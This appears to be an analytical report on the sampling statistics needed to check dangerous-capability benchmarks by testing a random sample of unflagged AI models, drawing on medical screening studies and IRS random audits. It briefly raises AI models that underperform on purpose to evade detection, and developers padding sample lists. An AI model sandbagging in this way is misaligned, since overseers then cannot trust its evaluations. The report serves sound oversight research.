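A developer that confirms 40 flagged versions and 20 unflagged ones has divided its 60 tests badly, at least for measuring sensitivity. If it tests *n*₁ flagged versions and *n*₂ unflagged ones, and the capability rates in the two groups are *p*₁ and *p*₂, then approximately:

- variance of the log odds of sensitivity = (1 − *p*₁)/(*p*₁*n*₁) + (1 − *p*₂)/(*p*₂*n*₂)

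With rates of 60% and 5%, testing 40 flagged and 20 unflagged versions gives a variance of 0.97, nearly all of it from the unflagged versions. The best split is about 10 flagged and 50 unflagged, which gives 0.45. Testing the same fraction of each group, 12 flagged and 48 unflagged, gives almost the same variance as the best split.

Irwig, Glasziou and colleagues (1994), in *Efficient study designs to assess the accuracy of screening tests*, used Begg and Greenes's formulas to find the best split between test positives and test negatives when verifying medical screening results. For a disease that affects 1% of people and a screening test with 70% sensitivity and 99% specificity, 6.2% of the people verified should be test positives, compared with 1.7% if equal fractions of positives and negatives were verified. The best split reduces the total number verified by about 11%. The reduction is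 about 50% when sensitivity is 30% and negligible when it is above 80%, so testing equal fractions of flagged and unflagged models is a reasonable default for a benchmark that the developer believes is fairly sensitive.

Developers test flagged models to decide what to do about them, so they can't move those tests to unflagged ones. But any tests added to measure the benchmark's accuracy should go to unflagged models.

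Medical researchers also have to change these fractions as a study goes on. *Accuracy of the Whooley questions and the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale* describes a study of depression in pregnancy in which researchers planned to interview 400 women who screened positive (54% of that group) and 200 who screened negative (6%). Fewer women than expected screened positive, so the researchers changed the target to 300 from each group and began randomly selecting one in six of the women who screened negative. An AI developer could do the same, provided it recorded when each fraction applied.

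Wruck, Yiannoutsos and Hughes (2006) suggest verifying cases in two steps, starting with those that best measure specificity and continuing only if specificity is good enough. A developer could then drop a benchmark that raises too many false alarms before searching for the models it missed.

### Sampling by score

An unflagged version that almost reached the trigger is probably more likely to have the capability than one that scored near zero. The developer can therefore divide the unflagged versions into bands by score, test a random sample from each, and weight the results by band size. Even the lowest-scoring band needs some chance of selection.

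The usual rule for dividing the tests is Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934:

- tests in a band ∝ number of versions in the band × standard deviation within the band

For a yes-or-no outcome with rate *p*, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is largest when half of the versions have the capability. If tests cost more in some bands than in others, the developer also divides each band's share by the square root of its cost per test, so making each test in a band four times as expensive halves that band's share.

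Suppose the 8 missed versions are spread over three bands as follows, and the developer can afford 40 tests.

| Band | Versions | Missed | Rate | Standard deviation | Size × standard deviation | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the trigger | 20 | 4 | 20% | 0.40 | 8.0 | 11 |
| Middle | 40 | 2 | 5% | 0.22 | 8.7 | 11 |
| Low | 100 | 2 | 2% | 0.14 | 14.0 | 18 |

The formula gives 10.4, 11.4 and 18.2 tests, which add up to 40 but total only 39 when each is rounded. Yang, Shepherd and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Two‐Phase Sampling Designs for Generalized Raking Estimators With Multiple Parameters*, note this drawback and describe an exact method for whole numbers, due to Wright. Here, Wright's method gives the remaining test to the band near the trigger.

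Suppose the tests find the capability in two versions from the band near the trigger, one from the middle band and none from the low band. Each tested version represents 20/11, 40/11 or 100/18 versions in those bands, respectively. The estimated number of missed versions is therefore 2 × 20/11 + 40/11, or about 7.3, and the estimated sensitivity is 77%.

The gain over simple random sampling is modest. This table shows how far the estimated number of missed versions would typically be from the true number, 8.

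| How the developer divides 40 tests | Near, middle, low | Typical error (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | Varies | 4.8 |
| In proportion to band size | 5, 10, 25 | 4.7 |
| Neyman allocation | 11, 11, 18 | 4.1 |
| Every version near the trigger, then the rest | 20, 8, 12 | 4.7 |
| Neyman allocation, guessing 0.1% for the low band | 16, 18, 6 | 5.9 |

Neyman allocation makes 40 tests about as informative as 50 random ones. Testing every version near the trigger loses almost all of that gain, because it leaves too few tests for the 140 lower-scoring versions. A developer that is too confident about its lowest-scoring versions does worse than if it had ignored the scores.

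The last of these mistakes also happens with real data. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, used automatic scores to decide which AI answers people should check. They allocated checks using uncertainty estimated from the scores. Across 19 question-answering systems, the effect on mean squared error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase, compared with proportional sampling. In the worst case, the answers in the top band had scores close to 1, so the rule cut that band from 25 checks to five. But people accepted only 77% of those answers, so the band was far from uniform.

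One protection is to add a constant to every band's estimated standard deviation. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, add 0.75, which is more than the largest possible standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome. In the three-band example, that would change the overconfident developer's allocation to 7, 11 and 22 tests and reduce the typical error from 5.9 to 4.3. Their paper is about active testing, in which evaluators pick the most informative cases to label. They sorted exam questions into bands by how much a smaller model's answers varied, and needed 22.9% fewer labels on average than uniform sampling for the same precision. Their pools ranged from 198 questions to over 12,000, so a developer with a few dozen distinct models can't expect such reliable savings.

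Staff suspicions can similarly guide the sample. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates its tests where failures seem likely, but mixes in draws from the full range of cases so that no weight becomes extreme. If a developer made half of its draws by suspicion and half at random from all 160 versions, each version's chance of selection on a given draw would be at least half of its chance under simple random sampling.

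The developer won't know the rates in each band beforehand, so it may want to test in waves and use the early results to plan the later ones. Yang and colleagues report that two to six waves have proved useful. With few tests, though, results from the first wave can be misleading. When Liu, Zou and colleagues used early results on the 19 systems to set the later allocation and then pooled all the results, their nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

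### Fitting a curve to the scores

A developer could fit a smooth curve, such as a logistic regression, for the chance that a version has the capability at each score, instead of estimating a separate rate in each band. Each test then helps estimate the rate for versions with similar scores, so the developer can estimate it even where it has tested few versions or none.

In the three-band example, suppose the developer knows the rates in the upper two bands (20% and 5%) but has tested nothing in the low band. If the bands are evenly spaced, a logistic curve through those two rates predicts 1.1% for the low band. That adds about one missed version instead of the true two, and gives an estimated sensitivity of 77%.

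So using the curve would have saved all 18 tests in the low band, with an error of two percentage points in the sensitivity estimate. But the estimate would have been the same if 10 of the 100 lowest scorers had the capability, when the true sensitivity would be 60%. Using the curve means assuming that the chance of a model having the capability falls steadily as its score falls. That assumption fails for a model that underperforms on purpose or one that evaluators never learned to prompt properly, and developers have most reason to look for these models. The only way to check the assumption is to keep testing some models in the low band.

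### Adding predictions to a few expensive results

Prediction-powered inference combines cheap predictions for every case with expensive results for a few. For unflagged models, the estimate is:

- average result among the tested versions + λ × (average prediction among all versions − average prediction among the tested ones)

Suppose 1 of 20 random tests finds the capability, a rate of 5%. The benchmark scores predict an average rate of 5% for all 160 versions but 7% for the 20 tested, because the sample happened to include too many high scorers. With λ = 1, the estimate falls by that 2-point difference, to 3%. This is the doubly robust formula again, with λ setting the weight given to the predictions, which have no effect when λ = 0.

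As with that formula, poor predictions don't bias the estimate, provided the developer chooses λ in advance. An updated version of the method chooses λ from the data. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this version improves on using the confirmatory results alone only with enough data, because the same few results are used both to make the estimate and to judge the predictions. The method's inventors had said that it would always help. For normally distributed data, it helps only if the correlation between predictions and results is above 1/√(*n* − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 tests. A safer version that splits the sample in two needs a correlation above 0.35 for the same number of tests.

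Those thresholds are only a rough guide because capability is a yes-or-no outcome, but they are discouraging. In the three-band example, even if a developer knew the exact rate in each band, its predictions would have a correlation of just 0.27 with actual capability. With the best λ, it could reduce the variance by only 7%. Most unflagged versions lack the capability whatever their score, so the score can't predict much.

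The gain is even smaller if the developer has already used the scores to choose its sample. Liu, Zou and colleagues found that after sorting cases into ten bands, the best possible linear correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%. They recommend starting with proportional sampling within bands and a simple weighted average.

### The cost of auditing rare errors

The rarer missed models are, the harder it is to measure how rare they are. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) proves a similar result for calibration, the match between an AI model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If the model's error rate is ε and an auditor checks *m* answers, no method can detect miscalibration as large as the error rate when *m* × ε is much below 1. The same scale applies to missed models. If 5% of unflagged models are missed models, a developer has to test 20 to expect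 to find one, and if 1% are, it has to test 100.

Wang also finds that the error in measuring calibration shrinks only with the cube root of the number of random checks, so halving the error takes eight times as many checks. An auditor who can choose which confidence levels to check needs only four times as many. The share of missed models is easier to estimate because it is a simple proportion, so its error shrinks with the square root of the number of tests. But if a better benchmark cuts that share from 5% to 1%, the developer needs about five times as many tests to estimate it with the same relative precision.

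Running more benchmarks can't replace confirmatory testing of unflagged models. Wang proves that without true answers, no amount of querying a model or using another model to judge it can guarantee a good estimate of its calibration. A developer with several benchmarks but no confirmatory results on unflagged models has much the same problem.

### Near-copies and new generations

Many of the 200 versions are nearly the same model. Suppose the 160 unflagged versions belong to 20 families of eight, and either every member of a family has the capability or none does. The 8 missed versions then make up a single family.

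If versions in the same family are alike, testing one from each family can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. A random sample of 20 of the 160 versions has a one in three chance of containing no missed version, but testing one version from each family would be certain to find the missed family. The developer could check whether family members are alike by testing a second version in a few families.

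Testing several members of each family wastes most of the effort. Stevenson gives the standard formula for the loss, known as the design effect:

- design effect = 1 + (*b* − 1) × ρ

Here *b* is the number of models tested per family, and ρ measures how alike family members are, from 0 (no more alike than unrelated models) to 1 (identical). Suppose a developer tests four versions from each of 10 families, and ρ is 0.8. The design effect is 3.4, so the 40 tests give about as much information as 12 independent ones. Stevenson reports that values of ρ above 0.4 are uncommon for diseases in people and animals, but near-copies of an AI model are probably much more alike than cows in a herd.

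The hypergeometric calculation still holds for the list of 160, because it requires only random selection, not independent versions. It doesn't extend to models outside the list. If the developer tested all 160 versions, it would know that its benchmark's sensitivity had been exactly 75%. But its evidence about the next family of models would be one missed family in 20. The 95% interval for that rate runs from 0.1% to 25%, and the 140 tests beyond the first in each family would not have narrowed it.

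Even that interval is valid only if the next family resembles the earlier ones. Prediction-powered inference has the same limitation, since Mani and colleagues require the tested and untested cases to come from a common distribution. If a new generation of models simply scores higher, bands can correct for the change, because the developer can apply the old rates to the new band sizes. With 40 unflagged versions near the trigger, 60 in the middle and 60 in the low band, it would expect about 12 missed versions instead of 8. But bands don't help if better tools or training have also made models more capable at a given score. The old rates would then be too low, and the developer could learn this only by running new confirmatory tests.

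Wang suggests giving an audit an expiry date, set by dividing the error the auditor can tolerate by the speed of change. If the missed-model rate rises by two percentage points a year and the developer can accept an error of three points, the audit's results are good for 18 months. The developer would need at least two rounds of testing to learn how fast the rate is rising.

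## How could a programme test unflagged models in practice?

A programme could run a fairly cheap confirmatory test on a random sample of unflagged models, then use an occasional laboratory trial to check that test. Running a laboratory trial for every sampled model would cost too much and take too long. This problem arises mainly in biology. In cybersecurity, a harder set of simulated attacks can serve as the confirmatory test, as it did for Gemini 3 Pro, and a developer can run the same attacks on its unflagged models.

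### Adding an unflagged model to a laboratory trial

Luca Righetti, a METR researcher who helped run the $1.9 million laboratory trial of 2025, writes that most of the costs are fixed, so giving participants another AI model is straightforward. If trials took place twice a year, as he proposes, each could include an unflagged model.

Adding an unflagged model to the list that participants choose from would reveal very little about it, because they could use stronger models instead. To get a result for the unflagged model alone, the organisers would need a separate group that used no other AI, and the extra participants would add to the study's cost.

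The group would also have to be large, because so few novices complete the tasks. Hong and colleagues planned for about 75 people per group, but only 6.6% of those without AI succeeded, far fewer than expected. This table applies their planning method to that 6.6% rate, with a one-sided 5% test and a 90% chance of detecting the effect.

| Effect of the model on the success rate | Success rate with the model | People needed in each group |
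|---|---|---|
| Doubles it | 13% | About 350 |
| Triples it | 20% | About 110 |
| Multiplies it by five | 33% | About 40 |

The exact test they eventually used would need somewhat more people. Participants could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions, so at an illustrative $20 an hour, 350 people would cost up to about $1.1 million in pay alone. Several models could share one internet-only group, but each model would need its own AI group.

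With one unflagged model in each trial and two trials a year, testing 20 models would take ten years. Spreading the 20 models across a single group wouldn't solve this, because the weak models' results would obscure a strong model's result.

Measuring success on an easier task would help more. About 55% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, and a trial could detect a rise to 75% with just under 100 people per group. But growing cells is only one of the skills an attacker would need.

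METR also suggests a "continuous" trial, which would recruit new participants as new models come out. The organisers could reserve some places for unflagged models and keep recruiting until they had enough people. They would also have to keep recruiting an internet-only group, because the internet is changing. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, note that search engines increasingly include AI, so participants meant to work without AI may get its help anyway.

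Either kind of trial would usually finish after the model's release. METR accepts this delay for closed models if misuse is unlikely, because the developer can strengthen the safeguards later. It does not accept the delay for irreversible releases, such as open-weight models. If the developer released an unflagged model with weaker safeguards because of its low score, the delay is riskier than it would be for a flagged model.

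### Testing older and open-weight models

An evaluator can test a three-year-old model if someone has kept a copy, whereas a doctor can't biopsy a patient as he was three years ago. A developer could therefore test past unflagged models without delaying a new release. Outside researchers can test open-weight models without the developer's permission.

Testing old models is difficult mainly because tools and prompting methods improve. If an old model passes the confirmatory test with this year's tools, it may not have had the capability when the developer first screened it. The evaluator should rerun the screening benchmark with those newer tools to see whether it would flag the model now.

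The evaluator also needs to know which version of the benchmark the developer used. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from a virology test. OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick one correct answer. When they had to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. A 40% trigger on the harder version would have flagged only o3, but no trigger on the easier version could have separated the two models.

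Old models are also more likely to be weak, so a long run of negative results may be weak evidence about the next generation. If an open-weight model tests positive, publishing its name would let attackers know which model to download, and the developer couldn't withdraw the copies already in circulation.

### A shared pool with a public draw

Several developers could submit their unflagged models to an outside body, which would test a random sample so that no developer could choose only the models it expected to be harmless. There is already some basis for such cooperation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, helped fund the 2025 trial, and staff from six AI companies helped design and run it. SecureBio, an independent evaluator, has assessed the biological risks of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, before their release.

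Pooling results across developers gives a much better estimate if they use the same benchmark and trigger. Suppose five developers each submit 32 unflagged versions, the outside body tests four from each, and all 20 tests are negative. If the developers all used the same benchmark and trigger, then with 95% confidence at most 20 of the 160 versions have the capability. If each developer used its own, the four negative tests for each benchmark could not rule out, at the same confidence level, that the benchmark had missed the capability in as many as 16 of the 32 versions.

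An outside body could choose AI models the way the 2025 trial assigned participants to groups. The trial's statistician used random numbers that a US government agency publishes at regular intervals. The researchers had registered in advance which times they would use, so nobody could try several draws and keep the most convenient. The outside body could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the list of models beforehand, which would keep the list secret but expose any later change.

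A developer could manipulate the list more easily than the draw, by leaving off a worrying version or padding the list with copies of a harmless one. Suppose it has ten unflagged versions, one of them worrying, and the outside body tests two. The worrying version has a 20% chance of selection, but adding 30 harmless copies reduces that to 5%. The body could prevent padding from having this effect by drawing families of models first and then a version from each. It should also require developers to register every version when they screen it, and it should secure a copy of each before the draw so that nobody can alter a model after learning it has been chosen.

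Some developers may refuse to hand over unreleased models for fear of theft. The outside evaluators could then work on the developer's own computers, though they would depend more on the developer to give them the right model.

### A cheaper test for all, and a costly one for some

A developer could give every unflagged model an intermediate test, such as a simulated laboratory task graded by experts, and then give the costly test to a random subset of those that passed and of those that failed. Suppose 6 of the 8 missed models pass the intermediate test, along with 15 of the 152 harmless ones, and the developer has the budget for 20 costly tests.

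| How the developer uses 20 costly tests | Typical error in the estimated number missed |
|---|---|
| 20 of the 160 at random | 7.3 |
| 7 of the 21 picked out and 13 of the other 139 | 5.3 |
| The same split, if the intermediate test picks out only 2 of the 8 | 7.8 |

In the second row, the 20 costly tests are about as informative as 34 random ones. If the intermediate test had the same blind spots as the benchmark, as in the third row, the developer could run 160 extra tests and end up with a slightly worse estimate.

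If each costly test were a laboratory trial at the 2025 price, 20 would cost $38 million. A more realistic programme would use a computer-based study with novices for each of the 20 and add a laboratory trial for only one or two. The computer-based study that found a large benefit from AI had 57 participants. Much smaller studies would save money but might be inconclusive. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists laboratory studies with 8 and 10 participants and describes the larger one as underpowered.

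Developers may already schedule regular evaluations that could include unflagged models. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies behind the leading developers, starts with cheap benchmarks and moves to full evaluations when a model crosses a threshold. The company then repeats the full evaluation at least every six months. A company could reserve one place in each round for an unflagged model chosen at random.

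All of these designs involve some danger, because evaluators must test whether people can do harm with a model whose safeguards are off or reduced. Hong and colleagues limited the risk by using a harmless virus and non-pathogenic bacteria, and by choosing tasks that did not form a single project. McCaslin and colleagues caution that harmless substitutes may not reproduce the real difficulties. Evaluators should take the same precautions with an unflagged model as with a flagged one, because the test is meant to check whether the low score was wrong.

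### How the US tax authority does it

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has a similar problem. It scores tax returns for signs of underpayment to help choose which ones to audit, so ordinary audits reveal little about underpayment on returns that look normal. The IRS therefore also audits a random sample. It uses the results to estimate unpaid tax and to update the models that select returns for audit, according to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO.

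The random sample is small. The Congressional Research Service's *Distribution of IRS Audits by Income and Race* reports that the IRS closed about 626,000 individual audits in the 2022 fiscal year. The random programme now aims for about 4,000 returns a year.

TIGTA's *National Research Program Tax Return Selection Process* (2022), a report by the tax authority's watchdog, describes how the IRS sampled returns for the 2017 and 2019 tax years. The IRS divided returns into 88 groups by income and other characteristics, and set a sampling rate for each. A computer gave every return a random number between 0 and 1 and selected the return if the number was no higher than its group's rate. For 2019, the chance of selection ranged from 1 in 65,005 to 1 in 202. Because every filed return had some chance of selection, the IRS can draw conclusions about returns it would never normally audit.

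Even the group with the lowest chance was meant to supply 1,118 returns, far more than the number of unflagged models any developer could test. AI developers can use the same design, but their estimates will be less precise.

The draw was mostly sound, but the IRS made a mistake when cutting the samples. It had selected more than 10,900 returns for each year, then reduced them to 4,000 because it lacked examiners. Staff did not record the starting numbers for the second random draw beforehand, so they could in principle have tried several until particular taxpayers stayed in the sample. TIGTA found no misconduct. IRS officials suggested choosing the numbers in front of outside witnesses in future, to avoid any appearance of "gaming".

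The IRS also kept auditing 862 of the taxpayers it had dropped from the 2017 sample because it had already found problems with their returns. That may be good enforcement, but adding those cases back into the sample would make cheating look more common than it is. An AI programme would have the same problem if it cut its sample and then finished testing only those dropped models that had begun to look dangerous.

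Another difficulty is that audits miss some underreported tax. GAO reports that the IRS estimated $145 billion a year in underreported individual tax for 2014–2016, then raised the figure to $278 billion to allow for what examiners had overlooked. Nearly half of the final estimate is therefore a statistical adjustment. The IRS says this adjustment is hard to check because it can't audit the same taxpayer twice. AI evaluators can have two teams test the same model, and should do so for at least a few models.

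Some sampled returns never got a full audit either. *National Research Program*, an article on the first round, reports that the IRS accepted 5.5% of the returns as accurate and checked another 3.9% by post. This saved effort, but any errors the lighter checks missed would count as honest reporting. The same problem arises in differential verification.

The programme has struggled to keep its funding and staff. Its predecessor ended amid cost overruns and complaints about intrusive audits, and by the early 2000s the IRS was relying on data from the late 1980s, according to GAO's *Tax Administration*. The new programme began with about 45,000 returns for the 2001 tax year, but the sample fell to 3,400 for 2016 and 1,500 for 2020. The IRS did not publish its estimate for 2014–2016 until October 2022. In March 2025, the division whose examiners carry out the random audits stopped opening new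 examinations for the rest of the fiscal year, as Taxgirl (2026) reports. If an AI programme took six years to produce results, hardly anyone would still be using the models it had tested.

Since the 2019 tax year, the IRS has also used AI to choose the sample. In a typical year, it draws 1,500 returns at random from groups that cover all taxpayers, and picks another 2,500 whose filers seem likely to owe a lot more tax. The random returns are much more useful for finding out what the scoring misses, though auditing the others may recover more money.

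### What developers should disclose

Readers can't correct a benchmark's accuracy estimate unless they know how many models the developer screened, flagged and confirmed, and why it tested the ones it did. A single table could hold all of this for the invented population.

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Screened | 40 | 160 |
| Tested because of the flag | 30 (18 had the capability) | – |
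| Tested after a random draw | – | 20 (1 had it) |
| Tested because staff were worried | – | 4 (1 had it) |
| Given safeguards without a test | 10 | – |
| No further action | – | 136 |

Suppose that before the draw, the staff named the four unflagged versions that worried them. A reader can count the one of those four that had the capability, then apply the draw's rate of 1 in 20 to the other 156 unflagged versions, which gives a total of 8.8 missed versions. If the ten untested flagged versions were typical, sensitivity is 73%. A reader who didn't know why each version was tested would see only that 2 of the 24 tested unflagged versions had the capability, and would estimate 13.3 missed versions and a sensitivity of 64%.

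Medical researchers have had a checklist for reporting diagnostic studies, called STARD, since 2003. The first version required them to report how many eligible people did not have the confirmatory test, and why. The 2015 version requires a diagram showing how many people went through each stage, and an explanation of how the researchers handled missing results.

Reviewers use QUADAS-2 to assess diagnostic accuracy studies. Its questions, which *Records Needed for Orthodontic Diagnosis and Treatment Planning* reproduces, include whether all patients had a confirmatory test and whether they all had the same one. *Can we trust published evidence on point-of-care tests for cholesterol?* used the tool and found that most of the studies it reviewed did not make clear how they had carried out the confirmatory test, so partial verification might have biased their results.

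A yes-or-no question misses important detail, though. A study that tested a random sample of negatives and properly corrected for the sampling would still get a "no" on the first question, so developers should publish the counts.

STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks, has 28 criteria, including the number of questions, how evaluators prompted the model and how human experts scored. None requires a developer to report how many other models it screened or left unconfirmed. This is partly because STREAM applies to individual evaluations in a single document and leaves uplift trials for later work.

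| | Who uses it | Requirement on unconfirmed cases |
|---|---|---|
| STARD | Authors of diagnostic studies | Show the numbers at each stage and explain how missing results were handled |
| QUADAS-2 | Reviewers of diagnostic studies | Judge whether everyone had the confirmatory test, and the same one |
| STREAM | Authors and readers of AI model reports | None for models |

One of STREAM's examples of good reporting describes a flagged-only rule, in which a score below 60% counts as strong evidence against the capability and a higher score leads to further testing. STREAM does say that developers should state which scores would rule out a capability and whether they chose those scores in advance, which helps readers see what a low score is supposed to prove.

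STREAM's standard for automated grading is more careful. If a model grades the answers, the developer must report whether anyone checked its grades against those of human experts or another automated grader. In STREAM's example, experts regrade a random 10% of the answers (192 of 1,920), whatever grade the model gave them. Applying the same method to whole models, by running confirmatory tests on a random sample whether or not they were flagged, would fill the gap left by testing only flagged models.

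Better standards won't help much if developers don't follow them. Reed and colleagues checked reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against the STREAM standard, and found that none of the three gave concrete conditions that would disprove its conclusions about capability. An obvious condition would be a positive confirmatory test on an unflagged model.

Secrecy is a weak reason for withholding the counts. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* lists material that evaluators may need to withhold, such as safety-critical data, test questions and findings that could help attackers. The number of models tested is none of these, although the name of a missed model might be. Under STREAM, the developer gives sensitive details to an independent body, which confirms in the published report that it has seen them.

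The counts describe a benchmark's record across many models, so they would fit better in a periodic report than in a report on one new release. Anthropic's Risk Report, for example, could include a table of them if the company added the versions it had screened but never released.
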